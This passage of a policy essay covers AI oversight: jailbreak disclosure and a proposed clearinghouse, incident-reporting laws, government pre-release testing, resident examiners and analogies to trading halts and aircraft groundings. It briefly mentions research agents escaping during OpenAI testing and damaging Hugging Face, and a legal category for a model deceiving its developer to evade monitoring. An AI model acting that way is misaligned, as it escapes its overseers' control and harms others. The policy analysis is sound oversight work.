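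- NDAs should cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They should also let researchers notify governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them. An independent expert should hear appeals, and the company should publish how often its leaders overrule one.
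- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should routinely share jailbreak data and fixes with one another.

In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would do for jailbreaks roughly what CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. It would check who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak against a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The details would stay under embargo for a reasonable period while developers fix the flaw. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would help the researcher publish, pay them a bounty from a fund that the developers finance, and release statistics on how quickly each model's flaws were fixed.

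Those statistics would help a review body a great deal. If one developer took 30 days to fix what its competitors fixed in 5, officials could tell that its process was slow without seeing any jailbreaks.

The common grade would help only if the clearinghouse could resist influence from the developers that funded it. It could face the same pressure to give low scores as they do. Public funding, or fees that don't depend on the grades, would reduce that pressure.

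Capacity could be a harder problem. AI tools are increasing the number of software flaw reports and the work of checking reports and repairing flaws, according to notes from a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program (2026), which gives flaws their standard reference numbers. CERT/CC already turns down some valid reports for lack of time. A jailbreak clearinghouse would have to test each submission on many models, and a weak jailbreak may work on only a fraction of attempts. Its staff would need quick ways to find the few reports that matter.

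### Sharing between companies

Some of this exchange already takes place in private. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in models (including jailbreaks), threats from particular attackers, and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership.

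The Forum has published no figures on how many jailbreaks its members share or how soon, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member sends a new jailbreak to its competitors the next day or adds it to a collection months later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for such figures.

### One form for many recipients

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only 3 let people report anonymously, and 8 coordinated with other organisations. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest 53. Most had a field for the model's name but not for details a developer needs to reproduce the problem, such as the version and whether the person used the developer's website or another company's product. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. The Forum's account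 could still be accurate, because its exchanges are confidential.

Many of the same researchers then built FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one form into a report for many recipients. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even when it is evidence, so the tool directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting a report. Everyone else answers at least six questions and can answer up to about 30. The tool suggests recipients, and the person makes the final choice.

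Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more of filling in forms. FLARE-AI could save much of that time, but when they released it on 1 July, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One connection is to CERT/CC's case-handling platform. Staff there will review the reports and contact affected companies if warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, but a developer can still ignore them.

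The US government has started its own clearinghouse, but for software vulnerabilities. Section 2(d) of the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days from 2 June to form it with other agencies. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them, and get patches distributed. The order addresses the problem of AI finding thousands of flaws in ordinary software. On a plain reading, the clearinghouse's job doesn't include jailbreaks, so it doesn't help a researcher who has found one in a chatbot.

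In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a confidential channel for reporting incidents, misbehaviour by agents, and near misses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nvidia, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face were among the companies that led the drafting.

### What the law requires companies to report

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers that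 don't sign must still report serious incidents.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports of a "critical safety incident". SB 53 lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
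- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, but New York still requires faster reporting. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the deadlines as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York's duty to report also begins earlier, when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), California requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred.

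| Rules | What the company must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | Same | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | Same | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | Same | 15 days |
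| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident, or reasonable belief that one has occurred | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

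The EU deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, so they don't limit how long detection can take. The first report can be short, but the code asks for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. New York's report is also short. According to IRMI, it must include the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents to the New York office.

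Article 73 of the AI Act sets a second group of deadlines, which are easy to confuse with the code's. Latham & Watkins give them as 2, 10 and 15 days. The article covers only high-risk systems and does not apply yet.

The California and New York laws both define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, and their penalties are modest for companies of that size. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the maximum in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version.

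A company may fear that its report will be used against it. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. The Commission's position also wouldn't stop an injured person from suing.

### Is a harmless jailbreak reportable?

If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and tells the developer, and nobody has used it to cause harm, the developer probably doesn't have to report it under any of the three sets of rules.

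In the EU, the categories in the code cover things that have already happened, such as a death, a disruption or a breach. The code's example of stolen parameters suggests that a cybersecurity breach means a break-in at the company or an attack on others, though someone could argue that getting past a safeguard also counts. News of a severe jailbreak might still reach the AI Office more slowly, through a revised safety report. OpenAI, for example, has promised to revise its report if its original case for a model's safety no longer holds.

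Three of California's four categories of critical safety incident require harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, so it doesn't apply here, where a user deceived the model. New York has a lower standard of proof, but a reasonable belief that a jailbreak exists is not a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The lower standard would matter if, for example, the company found in its logs that someone had used the jailbreak to get detailed instructions and there were signs of an attack.

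The laws therefore leave reporting voluntary at the stage when it could best prevent harm. One argument for this is that no agency could usefully read a report on each of the 157,000 breaks in Gray Swan's November contest. A duty to report only universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous domains would produce far fewer reports, but it would need a common definition of severity, which developers and governments are still working out.

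### One flaw and three companies

Suppose that on day 0 a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from companies A, B and C. Each company needs 7 days to fix it after hearing about it. All three are subject to the EU, California and New York rules, and New York's RAISE Act is in force. On day 40, a criminal who has independently found the same jailbreak tries to use it on C's model for an attack that would kill someone.

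At present, the researcher might join A's bounty programme and sign an NDA. A learns of the jailbreak on day 0 and fixes it on day 7. It shares the technique through the Frontier Model Forum on day 14, and B, another member, fixes it on day 21. C isn't a member, so it hears nothing. The attack on day 40 succeeds. C discovers on day 50 that its model was involved and fixes the flaw on day 57.

A clearinghouse would take perhaps two days to reproduce the jailbreak and find out which models it affects. It would tell all three companies on day 2, and they would fix the flaw on day 9, so the criminal's attempt on day 40 would fail.

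The legal duties begin only if the attack succeeds. C then has to report by day 53 in New York, day 60 under the EU code and day 65 in California, or within 24 hours of its discovery if people are still in imminent danger.

| Who learns of the flaw | Bounty with an NDA | Clearinghouse | Legal duty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Day 0 | Day 2 | No set date |
| Company B | Day 14, if A shares it | Day 2 | No set date |
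| Company C | Day 50, after the attack | Day 2 | Day 50, after the attack |
| Governments | Only if A agrees, or after the attack | Day 2 | By days 53 to 65 |
| The public | Only if A agrees, or after the attack | Day 47, if the embargo lasts 45 days | No set date |

With the bounty, the three models are exposed for 7, 21 and 57 days, or 85 in total. With the clearinghouse, they are exposed for 9 days each, or 27 in total. A's own users are slightly worse off, because the clearinghouse spends two days checking. The researcher could avoid that delay by telling A directly at the same time, unless an NDA forbids it.

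The reports required by law arrive too late to prevent this attack, but they could help prevent the next one if officials warned A and B. None of the three sets of rules gives officials a deadline for these warnings.

### When sharing helps attackers

Suppose each organisation told about a working jailbreak has a 2% chance of leaking it before the fixes are ready. Telling three companies then creates about a 6% chance of a leak. In the example, telling B and C early removes 60 days of exposure, while a leak would give attackers everywhere a working jailbreak for about a week. Unless the jailbreak is extremely dangerous, telling them early is worth the risk. But telling nine more organisations that can't fix anything would raise the chance of a leak to about 22% without shortening anyone's exposure.

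The companies that have to fix a jailbreak need to know the full technique. Governments can often do their part with less detail, such as which models are affected, how severe the jailbreak is and when the companies expect to fix it. Officials who want to check a company's account need more, and a few of them could reproduce the jailbreak in a secure setting.

CERT/CC's disclosure practices suit software flaws better than jailbreaks. Before publication, it may share a flaw with outside experts, sponsors, operators of critical infrastructure and even vendors whose products don't have it. After 45 days, it normally publishes the flaw with or without a patch, partly because the public needs to know about the danger. People who run a vulnerable program can then switch it off, but reading about a jailbreak that could help with a biological attack doesn't let the likely victims protect themselves,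 because they aren't the ones using the chatbot.

Publishing the full method could also help attackers even after the repair, because a retrained classifier may still miss a variant, and downloaded copies of an open-weight model may never get the fix.

A clearinghouse could keep CERT/CC's deadline but publish less when it expires. It could announce that a universal jailbreak exists, which companies it affects and which have fixed it, while keeping the prompts confidential. A slow company would still face public pressure, and attackers would learn little more than that a weakness exists. Even that would be of some use to them if a company has fixed nothing, so the clearinghouse might sometimes have to delay naming that company.

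Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed jailbreaks would be an attractive target for attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not keeping the reports it produces, but recipients keep their copies, so a report is only as secure as its least secure recipient. The tool preselects recipients based on what the report describes, and these can include incident databases that publish what they receive. A researcher reporting a working jailbreak for biological weapons should remove such databases from the list until the developers have fixed the flaw.

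## Government testing before release, and examiners inside companies

Incident reports reach officials after someone else has found a problem. Governments can also look for problems themselves. American and British testers examine some leading models before release, but they need the developers' permission, and their findings describe the model as it was when tested. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would instead station examiners inside the companies.

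### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examined Fable 5's safeguards in June, has testing agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI says it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

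The newer agreements let CAISI test a model before release and assess it again afterwards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may also hand over a version with some or all of its safeguards removed. Testers can learn how well the safeguards hold from the public version alone, but having the unguarded version also lets them learn what an attacker would gain by breaking those safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagreed about that gain in June.

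CAISI can't require any of this. It belongs to NIST, which develops standards and measurements and doesn't license products. A developer can withhold a model from testing, or release one that did badly.

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary access, but it is public that the institute needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 in April. A reviewer can compare that with the time the next model takes. The public has seen CAISI's verdict on Fable 5 only in Anthropic's summary, which gave no number to compare.

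### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. Besides a clearinghouse for software flaws, the White House order creates a way for the government to see powerful models early. Section 3 has these parts:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how good a model is at hacking.
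2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines when a model is good enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would count.
4. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

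Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that hands over its model for only three days has still taken part. An unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. But the period ends when trusted partners get the model, so officials may have it for more than 30 days before the public gets it.

The definition is based only on hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at cyberattacks.

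Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore can't use section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but the order doesn't take away their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce required a licence for Fable 5 under the export rules.

Companies also have reason to treat the voluntary part with some care. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. The law firm also thinks the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

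### A framework the public can't read

The administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret on 10 September. It remained secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

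That last uncertainty affects the British testers, who built a jailbreak for Fable 5 before its release. If the framework stops American companies from giving them early access, the companies will lose some of their most capable outside testers.

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the order as a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security, and the order includes a promise not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Those are reasons to make the system voluntary, but they don't explain why it is secret.

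There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the label. It's much harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing how long a test lasts or who can appeal the result.

Some critics think the system is already too coercive. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, objected that a developer can't refuse the label, even if it declines to hand over its model. He complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order tells officials to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn its result.

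The label formally has no consequences. But an administration official said in June that any model at the level of Claude Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and Conner describes the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. If Conner is right, Koopman's complaint is serious, because developers would need a licence under rules they can't challenge.

Others want a stronger system. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other organisations asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The signatories include FAR.AI, the left-leaning consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wrote that the companies' voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat,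 proposed mandatory standards with continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026).

Microsoft, one of the companies that CAISI tests, argues in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) that the law should require government testing of the most advanced models before their release.

### Auditors by 31 December

The administration's next step was another voluntary agreement, an AI safety accord that Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the accord has four layers of oversight, which include internal and external audits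 and scrutiny by company boards, and the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and a White House task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), citing Semafor. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

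Year-round monitoring by an auditor is closer to continuous review than a 30-day test is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) argues that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. An auditor with good access could help, but the company hires the auditor. Worry about future invitations affected even METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, and an auditor who wants a paid contract renewed has more to lose than METR did.

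### What a 30-day window misses

Fable 5 shows that a test before release may settle little. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release. Even if that is true, the evidence about Amazon's bypass arrived after the test.

Anthropic made significant changes to the product's safeguards on 1 July, 7 August and 1 September, all in the 84 days after launch. Three consecutive 30-day tests would have taken 90 days.

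Testing every such change would also strain CAISI. If its 40 evaluations began with the agreements of August 2024, it completed about two a month. If five developers each changed their safeguards as often as Anthropic did that summer, they would make about five changes a month. Rechecking one classifier takes less work than evaluating a whole model, so the real gap may be smaller, but CAISI would still have to choose which changes to test.

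CAISI's agreements already allow tests after release, but section 3 of the order lacks a trigger for them, such as a duty to tell the government when a safeguard becomes looser or a model gains a new tool.

The 30-day window comes before a planned release to trusted partners, so it doesn't apply to a model that never leaves the company. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the institutions that test models before deployment, but this would help in such a case only if deployment included use inside the company.

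Holding the government's test before a company's own staff may use a model would cover more cases, but it probably wouldn't have prevented this escape. The agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them, so a government test of the finished model would have come too late, unless officials had also been watching the company's tests.

### Examiners who stay

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency already assign teams of examiners to the largest American banks year-round. The examiners read internal risk reports, question managers, study one part of the business at a time and send written findings that the bank has to address. Most of this work stays confidential. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at operating nuclear plants.

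*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would apply both approaches to AI. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Teams of federal examiners inside the leading companies would then check whether each model's safeguards match its level while the company is still building it. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models but no say over content moderation or business decisions.

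The order of those steps matters because, without a hazard scale, an AI examiner could only check a company against its own promises. A nuclear inspector, by comparison, checks a plant against a long rulebook based on decades of engineering. The proposal acknowledges that nothing else works without standards, and six months is a short time to write good ones.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* describes a year at a fictional company called Unicorn AI. A law requires the company to host 10 to 12 examiners, who can read its test results and the records of who raised which concern with whom. They don't approve research or product decisions. Because they are there every day, they notice when an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, and they ask why.

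A separate group tests the models:

1. Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before its own staff start using a new model.
2. Specialists from a national laboratory get the model without its safeguards, along with 30 days and an isolated, government-controlled environment. They can have more time only if they ask in writing and give a reason.
3. If they find nothing in that time, Unicorn may start using the model.
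4. In the story, they find that the model has crossed a cyber threshold that Unicorn's own tests had put just out of reach. The lead examiner sends a letter, and Unicorn has seven days to submit a repair plan. Nobody at the company may use the model in the meantime, because Unicorn's own published safety framework forbids it.

In the story, Unicorn also has to report within four business days of handing much more of its research to AI agents. The executive order lacks this kind of trigger, although Unicorn's covers changes in how the company works rather than changes to a released product.

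The scenario is an illustration written by people who want the system adopted, so it's unsurprising that everyone in it behaves reasonably. It doesn't cover what happens if the company disputes the findings in court or the laboratory can't hire enough specialists.

It is harder to say whether examiners would have helped in the Hugging Face incident. With the access that Unicorn gives, they could have read the record of OpenAI's decision on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, to let the hacking test continue. They might have asked why a supposedly isolated test had set off a security alert, or they might have accepted the staff's explanation.

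### When examiners come to share the firm's view

An examiner who spends years in one company's offices depends on its staff for information. The examiner gets to know them, learns to see problems as they do, and may hope to work there one day. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. Beim reported in 2009 that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks and been too slow to press them about problems.

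AI companies might influence their examiners even more. They pay far more than the government, and much of the knowledge needed to judge their work exists only among their staff. *The Frontier Scenario* describes the resident team as "guests, not overseers", which may keep relations friendly but is a risky way for examiners to think of themselves.

Its division of labour is a better idea. The visiting specialists test the same kind of danger at every company, so they are less likely to grow attached to one and can see when one company's tests are unusually lenient. The resident team also makes its own estimates of how much research the company has automated, and officials compare these with the company's figures. Regular rotation, which nuclear inspectors are used to, would also help, though resident examiners would lose some of the familiarity that makes them useful.

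### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for evaluators to have a permanent presence inside companies. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that capabilities were advancing so fast that companies had to slow down to let safety work keep up. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators with employee-like access. By November it had begun working with some, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Part 2 also outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress.

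Under this plan, the government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it let a much stronger model help build the next one. The wait deals with a danger that tests before release can't catch. If a model with a hidden flaw does much of the work on its successor, the flaw may influence the successor before anyone outside the company has seen either model.

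Suppose a company produces a new generation of its model every four months and uses each one from the start to help build the next. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about seven months, so the company would finish fewer than two generations a year instead of three. The real slowdown would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

If only American companies observed the wait, a few such waits could use up much of their lead, since the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, so the plan depends a good deal on diplomacy.

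David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Here the phrase means that a leading company is asking for rules that would hold back its competitors, though it can also describe examiners who adopt a firm's view. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of Amodei for a related reason, noting that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf comes to a very different conclusion, objecting to leaving the industry to regulate itself.

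Amodei's September essay had already mentioned that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture, and the November essay says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is evidence about Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't answer the charge, because a rule can favour a company whether or not the company intends it to.

The charge fits the plan's audits and risk assessments better than it fits the wait. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they could protect Anthropic from newcomers unless the law exempted smaller developers. The wait looks like a poor way to hold back competitors, since it would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, though it could still help Anthropic if it slowed everyone equally and kept the current ranking in place. Sacks's objection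 is a good reason for officials, rather than Anthropic, to set the thresholds, but a weaker reason to have no examiners.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December, three bills would have given a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
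|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external use | Set binding standards, block a model's release, and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

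Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties, although only one sponsor is a Republican. It comes closest to resident examination, and its tests before internal use would cover models that the executive order misses. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. That would at least give developers published rules, which Koopman and Conner both found missing.

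The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would start work late. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost at once, but most of the Act's other measures would begin only after 18 months. OpenAI's models took less than 17 months to go from below the company's High threshold for cyberattacks to Critical.

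## Trading halts, aircraft groundings and proposals to stop AI systems quickly

The emergency halt orders in the SAFE AI Act would be new for AI, but other industries have had similar measures for decades. US stock exchanges stop trading within seconds when prices fall far enough, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a type of aircraft within a day. A bill in Congress and two research proposals would create comparable measures for AI, but none of the three has taken effect.

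### How stock exchanges halt trading

US exchanges stop all trading in shares when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below its previous close.

| Fall in the index | Length of the halt |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes |
| 13% | 15 minutes |
| 20% | The rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither can happen in the last 35 minutes of trading. The exchanges write the rule, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves it.

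*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by representatives of exchanges and trading firms, describes how a trading halt works. A computer reads the index once a second and sends an alert when the index crosses a threshold. The exchanges then halt more than 9,000 shares and funds. After the pause, the main exchange for each share or fund holds an auction to match the waiting orders, and trading resumes.

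The exchanges and the SEC decided years in advance when to halt trading, so nobody has to decide while prices are falling. The main exception in March 2020 was the Chicago futures exchange, whose staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading manually. That took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts were traded.

Individual stocks have their own trading halts. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* explains that each stock may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, so a stock averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell drops to $23.75 and stays there for 15 seconds, the main exchange pauses the stock for five minutes. The exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes, according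 to the website of the Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan, which sets these rules. The exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, drew up the plan after a sudden crash in May 2010, and the SEC approved it two years later (FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan*).

Even thresholds this simple went out of date. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) recounts that in 1988 the exchanges set the first threshold at a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12%. By 1996, share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. The exchanges raised the threshold, but when the first halts came in October 1997, at falls of 4.5% and 7.2%, the industry still considered them unjustified. The SEC then approved percentage thresholds, starting at 10%. In the crash of May 2010, the market fell 9% and recovered without a halt,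 so in 2012 the first threshold came down to 7%. A threshold for halting an AI system would probably need revising more often.

The exchanges also rehearse the halts in tests run four times a year by the systems that distribute market data. While preparing for a test in 2019, the exchanges found that they had different plans for reopening after a full-day halt. They agreed on a common procedure, which they have not yet had to use.

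### Do halts calm a market or speed its fall?

The current market-wide thresholds had never caused a halt until March 2020, when the pandemic led to four in eight trading days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
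| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after every halt. This doesn't show that the halts failed, because the news was bad and a halt can't change what companies are worth.

A more serious worry is that traders who see a halt coming will rush to sell before it, and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In 2016, a committee advising the SEC cited signs of it in China and suggested raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls in March 2020 were large and seemed to accelerate towards the threshold. But the WFE, a trade body for exchanges, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. On 11 March, the index fell 6.07% and then recovered some ground without reaching the threshold, which is weak evidence against a strong magnet effect.

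The evidence on whether halts calm markets is also mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that people also traded more and bought the stocks that had fallen hardest. It concluded overall that the halts helped to stabilise markets. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they calmed trading without doing harm. The SEC agreed that they did no harm but called the evidence that they calmed trading inconclusive. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, when prices normally swing most, so trading would probably have become calmer anyway.

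The SEC's interpretation seems the safest, because the exchanges were judging their own rule. The halts reliably stopped trading and let it restart, but it is uncertain whether the pause itself helped. In an AI emergency, a 15-minute pause would help only if someone could learn or repair something during it.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737-9

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order from the FAA to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. Normally the FAA publishes a draft and collects comments. In an emergency, it skips that step and sends the order straight to the aircraft's owners and operators, who must obey it as soon as they receive it.

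On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an emergency exit opening that planes with fewer seats don't need. The pilots landed safely, and none of the 177 people on board died. Alaska grounded its 65 737-9s that night. The next day, it returned 18 to service because they had recently undergone thorough maintenance checks.

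The FAA issued Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2024-02-51 that day. It grounded about 171 aircraft until their operators had inspected them and corrected any faults using an FAA-approved method. Alaska had to withdraw the 18 aircraft again because its own checks didn't satisfy the directive.

Nobody knew the cause yet. A month later, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing. The FAA could act without that finding because its rules require only an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design.

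Returning the aircraft to service took much longer. The FAA expected each inspection to last four to eight hours, but it had no approved method when it gave the order. Airlines found loose parts on other aircraft, Boeing had to revise its instructions, and the FAA wanted data from 40 inspections before it decided. On 24 January, it approved a procedure for checking the bolts, guide tracks and fittings, retightening fasteners and repairing any damage. Alaska resumed flying the aircraft two days later.

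The US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 also lasted 18 days, but Anthropic had to negotiate what would count as a repair. The airlines knew from the first day that an approved inspection would end the grounding, and once the inspection method existed, each aircraft could return to service as soon as it passed.

The FAA acted within a day largely because of arrangements it already had. The law gave it the power to ground aircraft, so officials didn't have to adapt a rule written for another purpose. Registration and manufacturing records showed which aircraft had the plug. Operators must report serious accidents immediately, and manufacturers must report certain defects within 24 hours, although the FAA would have learned of this accident without those rules.

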